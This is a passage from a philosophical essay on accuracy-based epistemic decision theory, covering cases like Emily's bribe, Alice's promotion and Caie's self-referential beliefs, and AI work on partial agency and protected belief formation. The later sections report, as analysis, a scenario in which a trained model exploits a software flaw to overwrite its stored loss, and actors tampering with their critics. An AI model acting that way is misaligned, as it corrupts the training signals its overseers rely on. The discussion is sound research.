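Konek and Levinstein derive both formulas from one rule, which is to prefer whatever you estimate to be most valuable. An act is valuable for what it brings about. They therefore take its value in a world w to be the utility of w multiplied by the factor by which the act raises the probability of w:

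[c(w ‖ A) / c(w)] × u(w).

If an agent's present credence c(w) in a world with utility 10 is 0.3, and the world's probability would be 0.4 if the agent acted, the act's value in that world is 10 × 0.4/0.3, or about 13.3. To estimate the act's overall value, the agent weights this figure by 0.3, which gives 4, the same as 0.4 × 10. The term c(w) always cancels in this way, leaving the causal formula. The value of a belief state in a world, by contrast, is its accuracy there, which doesn't depend on what the state brings about, so nothing cancels and the weights remain the agent's present credences.

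Konek and Levinstein argue for treating the two kinds of value differently by appealing to Anscombe's contrast between a shopping list and a detective's notes. They read it as a claim about what makes things good. A shopper's act is good if it makes the world match the list, and a note is good if it matches the world. Their most extreme example is God's belief that there is light when there is none. The belief has no epistemic value until the light appears, even if it is about to cause the light. Once the light appears, the belief is accurate, but having caused the light doesn't make it any better as a belief.

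Konek and Levinstein add that the formula for acts is not especially epistemic. Someone could use it to work out how much accuracy to expect from building the Large Hadron Collider or from reading a sister's diary. A person who leaves the diary alone may end up with less accurate beliefs, but has not been epistemically irrational. They see no reason to judge the act of adopting a credence differently.

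It is not even clear what that act is. Suppose Emily has two mental switches, and either would give her the same new credences. If she uses the first, the other children respond to her credence as before, but if she uses the second, each child has a 1/2 chance of coming out, regardless of what she believes. The two ways of adopting the same credences have different expected inaccuracies.

These arguments are good reasons to think that the formula for acts measures a kind of practical success. They leave open whether the formula for states measures epistemic rationality, and the puzzle cases are the natural place to test that.

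### Emily and Alice

How Emily's options compare depends on the credences she already has. The table uses the quadratic score and assumes ten other children. C₀ is again the proposition that there is a child in front of her.

| Credences | State, judged by an Emily who respects her evidence | State, judged by an Emily who took the bribe | Act of adopting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in C₀, 1/2 in each other child | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
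| 0 in C₀, 1 in each other child | 6 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 in C₀, 1 in each other child | 5 | **0** | 5 |

The first column keeps each of the other children's chance of coming out at 1/2 in every row. In that column, the credences that go with the bribe lose 1 point on C₀ and an average of 1/2 on each of the ten others, for a total loss of 6. The second column keeps the chance at 1, and in the last column it changes with the credences she adopts.

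Konek and Levinstein call an agent epistemically irrational if it prefers another credal state to its own, or ought to, given its evidence. Emily passes this test if she respects her evidence but fails it if she took the bribe, because she should then prefer the state in the last row, although she would lose by moving there.

The second column relies on an extra assumption, because a bribed Emily would have no regrets if she calculated with her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called Deference to Chance. If an agent is certain that the chances, given its evidence, yield a different expected inaccuracy from its own credences, it should adopt the chances' figure. Emily's evidence still includes the child in plain view, so the chance of C₀ given that evidence is 1.

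By relying on this principle, the theory partly assumes the verdict it was meant to explain. It counts Emily's state as irrational because her credences contradict evidence she should still be using, but going against her evidence is the very fault people find in taking the bribe. Konek and Levinstein also acknowledge that the principle isn't fully general. An imp could reward someone for holding inaccurate credences about the chances themselves, and that person would then defer to the wrong chances. The theory does explain well why Greaves felt torn, since she was drawn to the evidence by evaluating Emily's state and to the bribe by evaluating the act.

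Unless Alice's credence that she will be promoted is 1/2, she prefers a different credence to her own. Suppose hers is 0.2, which makes her chance of promotion 0.8. By her own estimate, the best credence is then 0.8, which would cut her expected loss from 0.52 to 0.16, so she is irrational at 0.2. But if she moved to 0.8, her chance would fall to 0.2, her expected loss would again be 0.52, and she would now prefer a credence of 0.2.

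The formula for acts also ranks 1/2 first, whatever credence Alice has now. Greaves thought it obvious that 1/2 is the only rational credence. Konek and Levinstein agree, but point out that if Alice's credence is 0.2, she does not rank 1/2 first among belief states.

In Leap, Bob's chance of jumping the chasm equals his credence that he will succeed. Whatever credence he has, he estimates that it is the most accurate one. Konek and Levinstein conclude that any credence from 0 to 1 is rational for him. The preference for 0 and 1 comes from evaluating acts of believing instead of belief states.

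### Beliefs that defeat themselves

Michael Caie's "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) presents a different challenge by arguing that the pursuit of accuracy can sometimes require incoherent credences. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require, for example, that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. In 1998 James Joyce gave what became the standard accuracy argument for coherence. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth in every possible world, so incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate.

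Caie's main examples are propositions about the agent's credence in them. Let L be "my credence in this proposition is not at least 1/2". L is true if the agent's credence in L is below 1/2, and false otherwise. Let x be the agent's credence in L and y its credence in not-L.

A coherent agent with credence x in L has credence 1 − x in not-L. When x is below 1/2, L is true and the total quadratic loss is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. When x is 1/2 or more, L is false and the loss is 2x², which is at least 0.5. So the best coherent option is credence 1/2 in each, with a loss of 0.5. But an agent with credence 1/2 in L makes L false, and could therefore be certain of not-L. Credences of 1/2 in L and 1 in not-L have a loss of only 0.25, which is lower than for any other pair, but they are incoherent because they add up to 1.5.

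Joyce's theorem still holds for this pair. Credences of 1/4 in L and 3/4 in not-L are closer to the truth whether L is true or false:

| Credences in L and not-L | Loss if L is true | Loss if L is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

But an agent that adopted the second pair would make L true, and its loss would be 1.125. The agent could never get the loss of 0.125 that makes the second pair look better in the last column.

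The same structure can arise without self-reference. Konek and Levinstein imagine that Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence in a promotion is below 1/2, and certain not to otherwise. On their account, Alice is irrational whatever she believes. If her credence is below 1/2, she should prefer credence 1, and if it is 1/2 or above, she should prefer credence 0. Incoherent credences don't help her, because if she has credence 1/2 in a promotion and 1 in its negation, she should still prefer credence 0 in the promotion.

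Konek and Levinstein accept that there are such dilemmas, and compare them to the case of Betsy, who has two buttons that pay money into her bank account. Sensors detect her preferences. The button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one button pays $10 and the other nothing. Whatever Betsy prefers, she is sure that some other preference would be better justified. Konek and Levinstein blame the world for this rather than the theory. That seems fair in Betsy's case, but anyone who hoped a theory of rationality would always leave some way of being rational will be disappointed.

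In *Epistemic Teleology*, Wedgwood rejects this consequence. He proposes that for every proposition someone can consider, some attitude towards it is perfectly rational. No attitude towards L is, so on this view L doesn't express a proposition that someone can consider. For causal versions, Wedgwood draws on Andy Egan and Adam Elga's result that someone who knows their own credences can't coherently be certain of being wrong about a proposition in this way. If an otherwise reliable informant tells them that they are, the only rational response is to doubt the informant.

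However, Alice could have excellent evidence from watching her boss for years. Wedgwood allows that she may know how her boss will respond to the credence she has *next week*. When next week comes, she must stop believing that her boss will respond this way to her present credence. Conditioning doesn't explain how she could rationally lose this belief, so Wedgwood concludes that conditioning only approximates how beliefs should change. It is hard to see why good evidence about her boss should stop supporting this belief just when it becomes relevant.

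### What expected accuracy is an expectation of

Joyce's comparison scores credences of 1/4 and 3/4 in a world where the agent holds different ones. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that the usual calculations of expected accuracy do the same, and so are not calculations of expected utility in the ordinary sense.

Carr's main example resembles Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that the chance of managing a handstand will equal the student's credence in managing it. If the student's earlier credence in success, conditional on this information, was 1/2, then conditioning on what the teacher said gives 1/2. Greaves and Wallace had proved that conditioning maximizes expected accuracy, but CDT and evidential decision theory both allow only 0 or 1 here, as they did for Bob.

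The proof contains no mistake. Greaves and Wallace averaged the accuracy of a credence function over all the worlds the agent considers possible, including those where the agent does not adopt it. Carr calls this quantity nonconsequentialist expected accuracy. But if someone knows the value of a quantity, their expectation of it must equal that value. The student knows that adopting credence 1 would lead to a loss of 0, yet the formula, calculated with the student's credence of 1/2, gives 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The second term comes from worlds where the student is certain of success but fails the handstand, which the student knows won't happen. So the formula doesn't measure how accurate the student should expect to be.

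Carr leaves open that the student may have a credence between 0 and 1. The teacher's information is perfectly symmetrical between success and failure, so an equally symmetrical credence should at least be permissible. The student might also have good evidence, perhaps from neuroscientists, that they tend to stay uncertain in such situations. It would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

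This leaves a choice between rules that consider the results of adopting credences and rules that ignore them. The first kind fits the idea that belief aims at truth, but it conflicts with conditioning and, in cases like Caie's, with coherence. The second kind preserves conditioning and coherence, but nobody can then justify it as a way of reaching the truth. Caie took his cases as a reason to give up coherence. Carr prefers to keep the second kind and admit that it still needs a justification.

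Konek and Levinstein evaluate states with the same formula that Carr says needs a justification, so the objection applies to them. They answer with an analogy about birthday presents. You could make sure that your partner wants your present by buying socks and slipping your partner a pill that creates a desire for socks. Or you could pay attention to what your partner already wants. The pill probably produces a better match, but paying attention is the better way to choose a present because it fits the present to the desire. They say that epistemic norms are likewise good means to accuracy "in the right way", by fitting credences to the world.

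The analogy describes the distinction well but doesn't fully justify it. The pill is a bad way to please someone because we value paying attention to a partner's wishes as well as matching them. But if accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic good, as Konek and Levinstein hold, it is unclear why the way of getting it matters. Requiring rational believers to respect their evidence would explain this, but it would again make evidence a second fundamental standard.

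Wedgwood is more open about this. In Wedgwood's theory, a rational belief state has the lowest expected inaccuracy according to a special probability function, which represents what the thinker's mental states make likely. Wedgwood pictures this function as an angel inside the thinker's head who knows everything about the thinker's mental states but is uncertain about much of the outside world. The angel always takes into account which credences the thinker actually has. Wedgwood reports that the theory agrees with Greaves's intuitive verdicts, but attributes those verdicts to the character of the probability function rather than to the value of accuracy. Wedgwood thinks it hopeless to derive everything about rational belief from accuracy. This is less ambitious than the programme Greaves was criticizing, but it does not claim to derive an answer that it has assumed.

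### Credences that nobody would use

In one of his two defences of the accuracy programme, a 2013 talk that Carr discusses, Joyce compared Caie's cases to a pill that turns people into one-boxers. A follower of CDT who will later face Newcomb's problem should take the pill if the predictor will respond to it, but one-boxing later is still irrational by CDT's standards. Likewise, someone facing L might do well to adopt credences of 1/2 and 1 and still have irrational credences afterwards.

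Carr replies that the analogy fails for the handstand. In that case, the act that maximizes accuracy leads to a credence of 1 or 0, and nothing is wrong with having either. The only possible complaint is that the student reached that credence by violating conditioning, but Joyce cannot both recommend the transition and condemn it. Konek and Levinstein avoid this contradiction by not judging transitions epistemically, but that leaves them with no objection to a student who jumps from 1/2 to 1 without learning anything.

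Joyce later replied, in a 2018 collection on epistemic consequentialism, that credences are to be used for making estimates and deciding what to do, not to be chosen. Suppose Emily takes the bribe and then has to decide whether to drive a lawnmower over the grass in front of her. Joyce thinks she would want to decide as if the child were there. In that case her credence of 0 is a sham that she adopted for its effects and would not want to rely on.

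To make this precise, Joyce adapts a test that Richard Jeffrey proposed for actions. A decision is ratifiable if it still looks best when one supposes that one has made it. In Joyce's version, before adopting certain credences, the agent supposes that it will adopt them and asks whether any others would then have higher expected accuracy. If we suppose that Emily will take the bribe, the ten other children come out and the first is still on the grass, so credence 1 in all eleven would be more accurate. The bribe is therefore not ratifiable.

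Greaves's deliberational version of CDT also evaluates credences by what looks best once the agent expects to adopt certain ones, and it endorses the bribe. But in Greaves's version, Emily considers what the other children would do if she adopted each alternative, whereas in Joyce's she compares all the credences against what the children would do if she took the bribe. Joyce's calculation is the same as in the second column of Emily's table.

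Joyce's reply therefore gives the same verdicts as evaluating states, but offers a different reason for caring about them. The reason is attractive because it explains why the effects of holding a credence are irrelevant. Those effects would occur even if nobody relied on the credence. But the reason depends on Emily still having some trust in her eyes. If a drug or an operation made her sincerely certain that the grass was empty, she would drive the mower over it, and her credence would not be a sham. The test would still reject the bribe, because she applies it beforehand, when she sees the child and believes it is there, so the verdict again depends on her evidence.

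The ratifiability test also seems too strict. Many people have a definite credence without being certain what it is. Someone might regard a bet at 2:1 as exactly fair, and so have a credence of 1/3, without being willing to bet everything they own that they have that disposition. On the supposition that they adopt this state of mind, an otherwise identical state that included certainty about their own credence would be more accurate, so the test rejects the uncertain state. Carr had raised a similar problem for every rule that considers the results of adopting credences. Such rules forbid any doubt about one's own credences, although psychology is an empirical subject and introspection can be wrong.

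### When every credence would be right

The replies divide over Leap and the handstand. In Konek and Levinstein's theory every credence is rational, and Joyce's test gives the same result, since supposing that Bob will adopt a credence of x makes x the best one. Wedgwood agrees, and thinks the temptation to favour 0 or 1 is practical, because certainty leads to a clear decision to jump or to look for another route, whereas a credence of 1/2 leaves Bob with a difficult and frightening choice. If Bob were at the edge only idly wondering whether he could make the jump, a credence of 1/2 would not seem worse than certainty.

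According to Carr, if Bob conditions on the information that his chance of success will equal his credence, he should adopt whatever credence he previously had in success given that information. This gives him a single number but doesn't restrict his earlier opinion, so someone with a different earlier opinion would be just as rational in adopting a different number. Apart from his earlier opinion, none of these theories gives Bob a reason to prefer one self-confirming credence to another.

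A case from Carr casts doubt on treating a stable credence as a well-supported one. Suppose the chance of H will be 0.5 higher or lower than whatever credence the agent adopts in H, except that a credence of 0.79 makes the chance exactly 0.79. Carr uses the case to argue against scoring credences by their distance from chance, and denies that it gives any reason to think the evidence supports H to degree 0.79. But by Konek and Levinstein's test, 0.79 is the only rational credence. They could reply that the evidence does support 0.79 once the agent has that credence and knows it. That reply is reasonable, but it concerns an agent who already has the credence. Alice's credence of 1/2 has the same standing, and may seem more natural only because 1/2 is a familiar way to express ignorance.

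### Whether anything is left to decide

If states are what matter, it is unclear in what sense an epistemic decision theory is still about decisions. Konek and Levinstein grant that their account identifies which states are bad for an agent to be in, but not what the agent should do. They suggest that in a loose sense, an act of adopting credences is rational if it leads to an acceptable state. Alice's case shows how loose this sense is, because she would never reach 1/2 by simply moving to the state she preferred each time. She would go from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.2, and so on forever. She needs some further procedure, such as moving only part of the way.

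Wedgwood thinks the comparison with decisions is misleading because a belief is a lasting state, more like an intention than an act. Greaves's agents also move from one set of credences to another without learning anything, and Wedgwood sees no reason why they shouldn't keep the ones they had. Wedgwood thinks the cases make sense because readers imagine that Bob has just learned how his confidence affects his jump, and ask how he should respond. On this reading, Bob is updating on evidence, like the listener in the die example.

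Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, offers two interpretations of a theory that ignores the results of adopting credences. On the first, the theory evaluates credence functions as mathematical objects, which have no effects and exist in every world whether or not anybody holds them, so nobody is making a decision. On the second, it is a decision theory that leaves out information about which person in the world is the agent. Emily would then rank credences as if the Emily on the lawn were someone else. Carr does not choose between them, but thinks the puzzles all arise because epistemic decision theories treat the beliefs they evaluate as parts of the system those beliefs are meant to represent.

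A milder view allows some decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes epistemic norms as governing mainly belief states, but also the activities by which people acquire them, such as gathering evidence. On this view, choosing how to inquire is a real decision, as in metareasoning, and evaluating the resulting credences is a separate matter.

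In the same 2018 collection, Richard Pettigrew argued that Konek and Levinstein's reply fails. He accepted the consequentialist theory and blamed its conflict with people's intuitions about the bribe on the intuitions. Julia Driver suggested that distinguishing wrongness from blameworthiness could soften the objection. The *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, a review of the collection, says that technical achievements have sometimes obscured what separates consequentialism from its rivals. This complaint has some merit, since Konek and Levinstein reach nearly the same verdicts as Wedgwood on Emily, Bob and Alice but classify their theory differently. They still call it consequentialist because the value of a state settles whether it is rational to be in it, while Wedgwood avoids the label because the value of a belief does not derive from its consequences.

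The distinction between states and acts does not solve the practical problem for an agent that really could set its own credences. Suppose such an agent cared only about accuracy and found itself in Emily's garden. It ought to take the bribe, according to Konek and Levinstein's own formula for acts. It would then be epistemically irrational, but it would still take the bribe because it chooses by evaluating acts.

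## One-way optimization and protected belief formation, 2018 to 2024

A designer could stop an agent from taking Emily's bribe by keeping its goals from influencing the part of it that forms beliefs. From 2018, a small group of AI theorists discussed whether such an agent could work well, mostly in informal essays and the comments on them. Some suspected that the usual order, in which an agent forms beliefs before making decisions, was a mistake.

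### Knowledge as freedom to choose

Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Knowledge is Freedom*, tried the opposite order and defined what an agent knows in terms of what it can do. Let E be the set of environments the agent might be in. A policy p assigns an action to every environment, and P is the set of policies the agent could carry out. A fact is a function φ that sorts environments into groups, such as those where the bridge is sound and those where it isn't. For each group f, pick any available policy c(f). Together these make a conditional policy,

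p(e) = c(φ(e))(e),

which looks up the group that environment e belongs to and does what the policy for that group prescribes. The agent knows the fact if every conditional policy built in this way is also in P.

An engineer who has not inspected the bridge can follow a policy of always crossing or never crossing. If she can also cross exactly when the bridge is sound, or exactly when it is unsound, then she knows whether it is sound. An inspection that is right nine times in ten lets her know what the inspection indicates, but not whether the bridge is sound, because the two are only correlated. The definition doesn't use credences, and Garrabrant had no account of how it fits with probability or proof.

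Garrabrant's definition does cover the choice of what to think about. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 matters to the agent, which has time to work out whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. This agent has strictly more policies than one that can only work out whether the number is odd. Yet by the definition it does not know whether the number is odd, because it can't combine a policy of acting on the number's size when the number is odd with some other policy for even numbers. An agent can therefore lose knowledge, as defined here, by gaining options. An agent with only one available policy knows everything, since it has no different policies to combine. A commenter suggested that knowledge should also require the agent to have policies that treat the groups (here, odd and even numbers) differently.

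Garrabrant then proves that an agent with a real choice cannot know its own action. The agent is now part of the environment, so its action is a fact about the environment. Suppose it could do a whatever happens, and could also do b whatever happens. If it knew its own action, it could combine these into the policy "do b if my action is a, and do a otherwise". No environment is consistent with an agent carrying out that policy, so the agent does not know its action. Garrabrant admits to being confused about what "could" means here, but finds it suggestive that an agent with options does not know its own choice.

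Garrabrant (2020) later developed the idea in *Cartesian Frames*, using tables with a row for each act, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. In this framework, an agent controls a set S of worlds if one of its acts always leads to a world in S and another always leads to a world outside S. It observes S if it can carry out every policy that is conditional on S. This means that for any acts a₀ and a₁, it has an act that gives the same result as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same result as a₁ whenever it is not.

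No agent can both control and observe the same set S. If one could, control would give it an act a₀ that always leads outside S and an act a₁ that always leads into S. Observation would let it take a₀ if the outcome is in S and a₁ if it is not, but this conditional act would have to lead outside S whenever it led into S, and the reverse. So if an engineer can choose whether she will conclude "sound", that choice cannot respond to her conclusion. She can respond to the inspection, but then the inspection is her input and the conclusion is her output.

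*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version for philosophers, treats an agent's free choice among acts as the most basic ingredient. In one example, a driver values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway at 5 in any weather. By the 2018 definition, a driver who knows the weather has further options, such as taking the seaside road only if it is sunny, which is worth 5, 5 and 7 respectively. As in Good's theorem, knowledge is useful here because it lets an agent choose separately for each case.

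### Does decision theory come first?

In the comments on *Knowledge is Freedom*, Garrabrant concluded more broadly that decision theory must come before the theory of belief or together with it. Garrabrant's example was magic that works only for those who believe in it. An agent can adopt that belief for its benefits only if its decision-making can influence its beliefs. Part of the claim was that an agent's decision-making system should interact with its belief-forming system, or sit inside it, instead of only receiving its results. Garrabrant also suspected that researchers would understand both subjects better if they stopped trying to settle the theory of belief first.

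One commenter objected that decision theory is for fair situations, in which the world responds only to what an agent decides. If the world can also respond to an agent's internal state, no decision theory can be best, because for any theory, the world could punish agents for using it.

Garrabrant offered four more arguments. An agent that can prove what it will do before deciding may reason absurdly about its other options, since anything follows from a false assumption. Complete class theorems, which derive probabilities from an agent's unwillingness to accept needlessly bad outcomes, suggest that decisions justify having beliefs. The Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who may wake several times without remembering it, becomes clearer when one asks which bets she should take rather than what she should believe. Finally, an agent must at some point think about how to think about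 what to think about. The commenter found the first and last arguments strong, and agreed that choosing which theorem to prove next is a good use of decision theory. Another commenter worried that thinking about how to think leads to a regress.

No agent can do well in every world where outcomes depend directly on its beliefs, as the fairness objection holds. But the magic case, like James's climber, rewards a belief that an agent with any theory might have, rather than punishing a particular theory. Roughly similar cases occur in ordinary life. The regress is also a constraint, though metareasoning models handle it by leaving some procedure unevaluated.

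Garrabrant's argument about thinking requires only that an agent can choose its computations, for example by choosing which theorem to prove. The agent can do that and still accept whatever result it gets. The example of magic requires more, because the agent must adopt a belief for its effects. Someone could therefore accept the argument about thinking and still deny that an agent's goals should influence what it concludes.

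### A loss with two channels

Ordinarily, when a belief and the world disagree, we change the belief. Abram Demski asked how a learning process could work in this one-way manner, given that changing the world would also remove the disagreement. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski writes a predictor's loss as a function of two arguments,

L(w, w\*),

where w and w\* are both the predictor's own parameters. The first argument covers the quality of the predictions. The second covers the influence that the predictions have on the data. One-way learning lowers the loss through w while treating w\* as fixed, even though any change to w also changes w\*.

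Programmers of neural networks can do this literally. A network learns by following a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and a "stop-gradient" instruction excludes a chosen path from the calculation. Demski compares the result to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where each player's strategy is the best response to the others' strategies, even if the others chose theirs because they knew what that player would do. A driver in a game of chicken might do better by becoming known for never swerving, but the equilibrium calculation ignores that benefit.

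In Emily's case, the second channel outweighs the first. Suppose there are ten other children, her credence that a child is in front of her is x, and her other credences are as accurate as they can be. Raising x makes her more accurate about the child in front of her, which changes her expected loss at a rate of −2(1 − x). It also makes the other children less predictable, which changes the loss at a rate of 5(1 − x). At x = 0.8, the rates are −0.4 and 1. Their sum is positive, so a process that follows both channels lowers x until Emily denies that the child is there. A process that follows only the first channel raises x to 1, the credence her evidence supports.

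This procedure for changing beliefs gives the same verdict on Emily as evaluating belief states the way Konek and Levinstein do. It also lets Alice stop jumping between 0.2 and 0.8, since small steps through the first channel take her up to 1/2, where she stays.

Demski calls agents that ignore some of their influence partial agents. Other examples include an agent that changes the world to suit its values but never its values to suit the world, and an agent that respects an off switch. Causal decision theory (CDT) is more partial than evidential decision theory (EDT), because it counts fewer connections as legitimate ways of getting what the agent wants. The comparison with the one-way learner is only rough, because CDT leaves out non-causal influence, whereas the one-way learner ignores Emily's effect on the other children even though it is causal. Demski described these ideas as very rough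 intuitions and thought the concept of partial agency was probably confused.

### Why manipulation fails to pay

According to Demski, much of this behaviour can arise without a stop-gradient instruction. In supervised learning, a system answers a series of questions and adjusts itself after seeing each correct answer. Suppose it could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next one much easier. The parts of the system that did this would take the whole penalty on the first question, but every part able to give the easy answer would benefit equally on the next. That includes parts that had taken no penalty, which Demski compares to parasites.

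Suppose, for example, that a predictor mixes two hypotheses, a manipulator and a free rider, and reweights them by Bayes's rule. On every odd-numbered question, the manipulator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the free rider gives it 0.5. As long as the manipulator has enough weight to influence the data, both give the correct answer to the next, even-numbered question a probability of 0.99. Without manipulation, both would give every correct answer a probability of 0.5.

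| Behaviour | Probability of both correct answers in a pair |
|---|---|
| Free ride while the other manipulates | 0.495 |
| Manipulate | 0.396 |
| Neither manipulates | 0.25 |

The predictor as a whole is more accurate with manipulation than without it. But each pair of questions multiplies the manipulator's weight, relative to the free rider's, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the manipulator starts with nine times the free rider's weight, the two are about equal after ten pairs, and the manipulator keeps losing weight until it can no longer influence the data. The predictor loses the extra accuracy because its parts don't cooperate. Demski thinks we should want this from a system meant to fit its beliefs to the world.

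Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect rewards over time, lacks this protection because it credits earlier actions for later rewards. The protection in supervised learning is not certain either, because the features that cause the manipulation might also be the ones that exploit the easier question, and they would then be credited with the whole benefit.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested in the comments that the effect arises because learning algorithms treat each piece of data as an independent sample, so they cannot represent how one answer influences the next question. Demski agreed at first but then gave Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable hypothesis, as a counterexample. It does not assume independent samples, but like the calculation above, it still scores each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, regardless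 of how much influence the hypothesis had at the time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, raised a more serious objection. Demski's argument shows at most that a learner will not give a less accurate answer now to make later questions easier. The learner could still interfere with the current question. Training might produce a model that pursues a goal of its own, such as a low number in the memory location that stores the loss. That goal would lead it to give good answers to a wide range of questions. But once it had learned enough about the computer, it might produce an output that exploited a software flaw to overwrite the stored loss or the stored correct answer.

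Another commenter thought this unlikely, because training would favour goals that are simpler to specify in terms of the model's input. Dai replied that a model with a simpler goal would score worse if the training data were diverse enough, so sufficient training might favour the goal of changing the stored loss. Demski conceded that ignoring the future is weaker than fitting beliefs to the world, but maintained that it gets a learner much of the way there. That seems fair, since the argument about parasites explains why one kind of manipulation tends to disappear but gives little indication of what a capable model would do with the question it is given.

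Shah also doubted that one-way optimization was the right way to understand belief. People want accurate beliefs for the sake of other things, Shah argued, so the important distinction may be between means and ends. Demski accepted that accuracy is usually a means, but replied that we still need to explain why people change their beliefs to match the world rather than the reverse. For example, a person who wants to know the time in order to catch a train looks at the clock and does not reset it.

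### Keeping goals away from beliefs

A later essay in Demski's sequence, also called *Partial Agency*, discusses credit assignment in agents that must learn how to act. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a system to change in response to success or failure. This is fairly easy for predictions. Someone who gave rain a probability of 0.3 and then got wet knows to adjust upward. It is harder for actions, because the agent sees only the result of the action it chose. Someone who takes the coastal road and arrives late does not know whether the highway would have been even slower.

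Learning systems often get around this by making predictions first. In actor-critic learning, a critic learns to predict the total reward to come, while an actor chooses actions. If the critic's prediction rises after an action, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The critic in effect supplies the information about alternatives that experience does not provide.

The arrangement works only if the actor can't tamper with the critic. Otherwise the actor's easiest way to look successful is to make the critic predict success. A similar problem arose decades earlier in John Holland's classifier systems, an artificial intelligence method in which a rule that produced a good output received a reward and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules accumulated reward by activating useful ones without contributing anything themselves. An agent whose goals can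 influence its belief-forming part seems open to the same kind of corruption.

But Demski was also unhappy with walling off belief formation. An agent with limited computing power has to focus on predicting what matters to it, and a complete wall would stop its goals from guiding what it predicts. The wall would also in effect split the agent in two, with one part choosing acts for their utility and the other forming beliefs for their accuracy. If the part that pursues utility were free to redesign the whole agent, it might remove the wall, and with it the structure that let the agent learn to act. Demski therefore suspected that such an agent could not tile, meaning that it would not preserve its own design when free to change it.

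The wall also seems to prevent a useful kind of thinking. A commenter pointed out that people solve a difficult integral by searching through possible manipulations, much as they search through possible plans. Demski thought that highly capable agents would need to search over steps of inference in this way, without letting their goals bias the results.

This part of the dilemma may be less severe. An agent that searches for a way to solve an integral chooses its next step, but the rules of calculus determine whether the step is valid, so it can search freely without being able to write in an answer it likes. It might still choose its steps with an ulterior motive, as Kelly's nervous parent chose to telephone. But if its credences satisfy Skyrms's condition M, its expected later credence must equal its present one, which limits what it can achieve by doing so. The case of an agent that has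 to learn which inferences are valid remains difficult, because that agent cannot begin with rules it already has reason to trust.

Learning to act may not always require a separate predictor. Shah mentioned REINFORCE, which makes actions more or less likely based on the reward that follows, without predicting that reward. Demski first answered that it relies on dividing experience into separate episodes. Shah then described a version without episodes, which gives an action less credit the longer ago it happened. Some credit goes to the wrong actions, but these errors should average out. Demski came to regard this as a plausible counterexample, though one that might still depend on the agent repeatedly returning to similar situations.

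### Replies to the dilemma

One commenter denied that a predictor is a second agent with accuracy as its goal. A standard predictor doesn't search through possible belief states for the most accurate one. It follows a fixed procedure that tends to make it more accurate. Demski agreed and admitted dramatizing the issue. In the revised description, an agent is built on top of machinery that is not itself an agent. There are no longer two agents with rival goals, but the machinery still needs protection because the agent could have reasons to tamper with it.

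Another commenter compared their own beliefs to a pocket calculator, a tool that serves its owner's goals without having goals of its own. On this view, a good design would let goals influence what the agent attends to but make it difficult for them to corrupt its beliefs outright, so beliefs and goals need not be perfectly separated. People may already work this way, since they can direct their attention but, as Williams observed, cannot simply decide what to believe.

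Demski suggested that it would help if the belief-forming part knew what the rest of the agent was doing. One example is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A reasoner using this algorithm cannot reliably fool it while the hardware and inputs remain intact, because the algorithm learns about the reasoner's plans and compensates for them. Limited influence therefore looks workable for ordinary beliefs. It gives less guidance about Emily, whose belief-forming part could know all about the bribe and still find that accepting it improves accuracy.

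Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, questioned the separation itself. In Kosoy's approach, an agent's hypothesis may leave some probabilities unspecified, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result among the probabilities the hypothesis allows. The correct way to update such a hypothesis depends on the agent's utility function. Kosoy was still somewhat confused about the exact rule when first replying, and supplied a definition later.

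A standard kind of urn problem shows why utility is relevant. An urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives a fixed prize. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is correct. The table gives the worst expected payoff of each bet, first as part of a plan made before the draw, and then after the agent hears "not yellow" and conditions separately on each possible proportion.

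| Bet | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, judged in advance | **1/3** | 1/3 |
| Black, judged in advance | 0 | **2/3** |
| Red, after conditioning | **1/3** | **1/3** |
| Black, after conditioning | 0 | 0 |

If yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on black, because it then loses only if the ball is red. After conditioning on the announcement, it prefers red, since there may be no black balls. It therefore abandons its plan, even though the plan already took the announcement into account.

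Kosoy's rule prevents this by keeping, along with each possible proportion, the payoff the agent would have expected from the yellow balls. An agent that uses a single probability function does not need to keep this payoff, because it adds the same amount to both bets and so cannot change which is better. When there are many possible proportions, the amount varies from one proportion to another and can change which proportion is worst for each bet. The agent's updated beliefs must therefore depend on what it stood to gain in a case that it now knows did not happen.

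In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy credited an equivalent update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who had earlier expressed it in terms of orderings of policies. The host, Daniel Filan, explained the aim with an example in which an agent has a preference today about what to do tomorrow if it is sunny. If tomorrow is sunny, the agent should still have that preference.

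Kosoy's reply shows that one standard, the value of the whole policy judged in advance, can govern both updating and action. But the agent still does not choose beliefs because it would like to have them. Its initial hypothesis and utility function determine the update, as the prior and the evidence do in ordinary conditioning. So the reply answers the complaint about two agents in one better than the complaint that a protected agent can't search over its own inferences.

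### Is any system purely epistemic?

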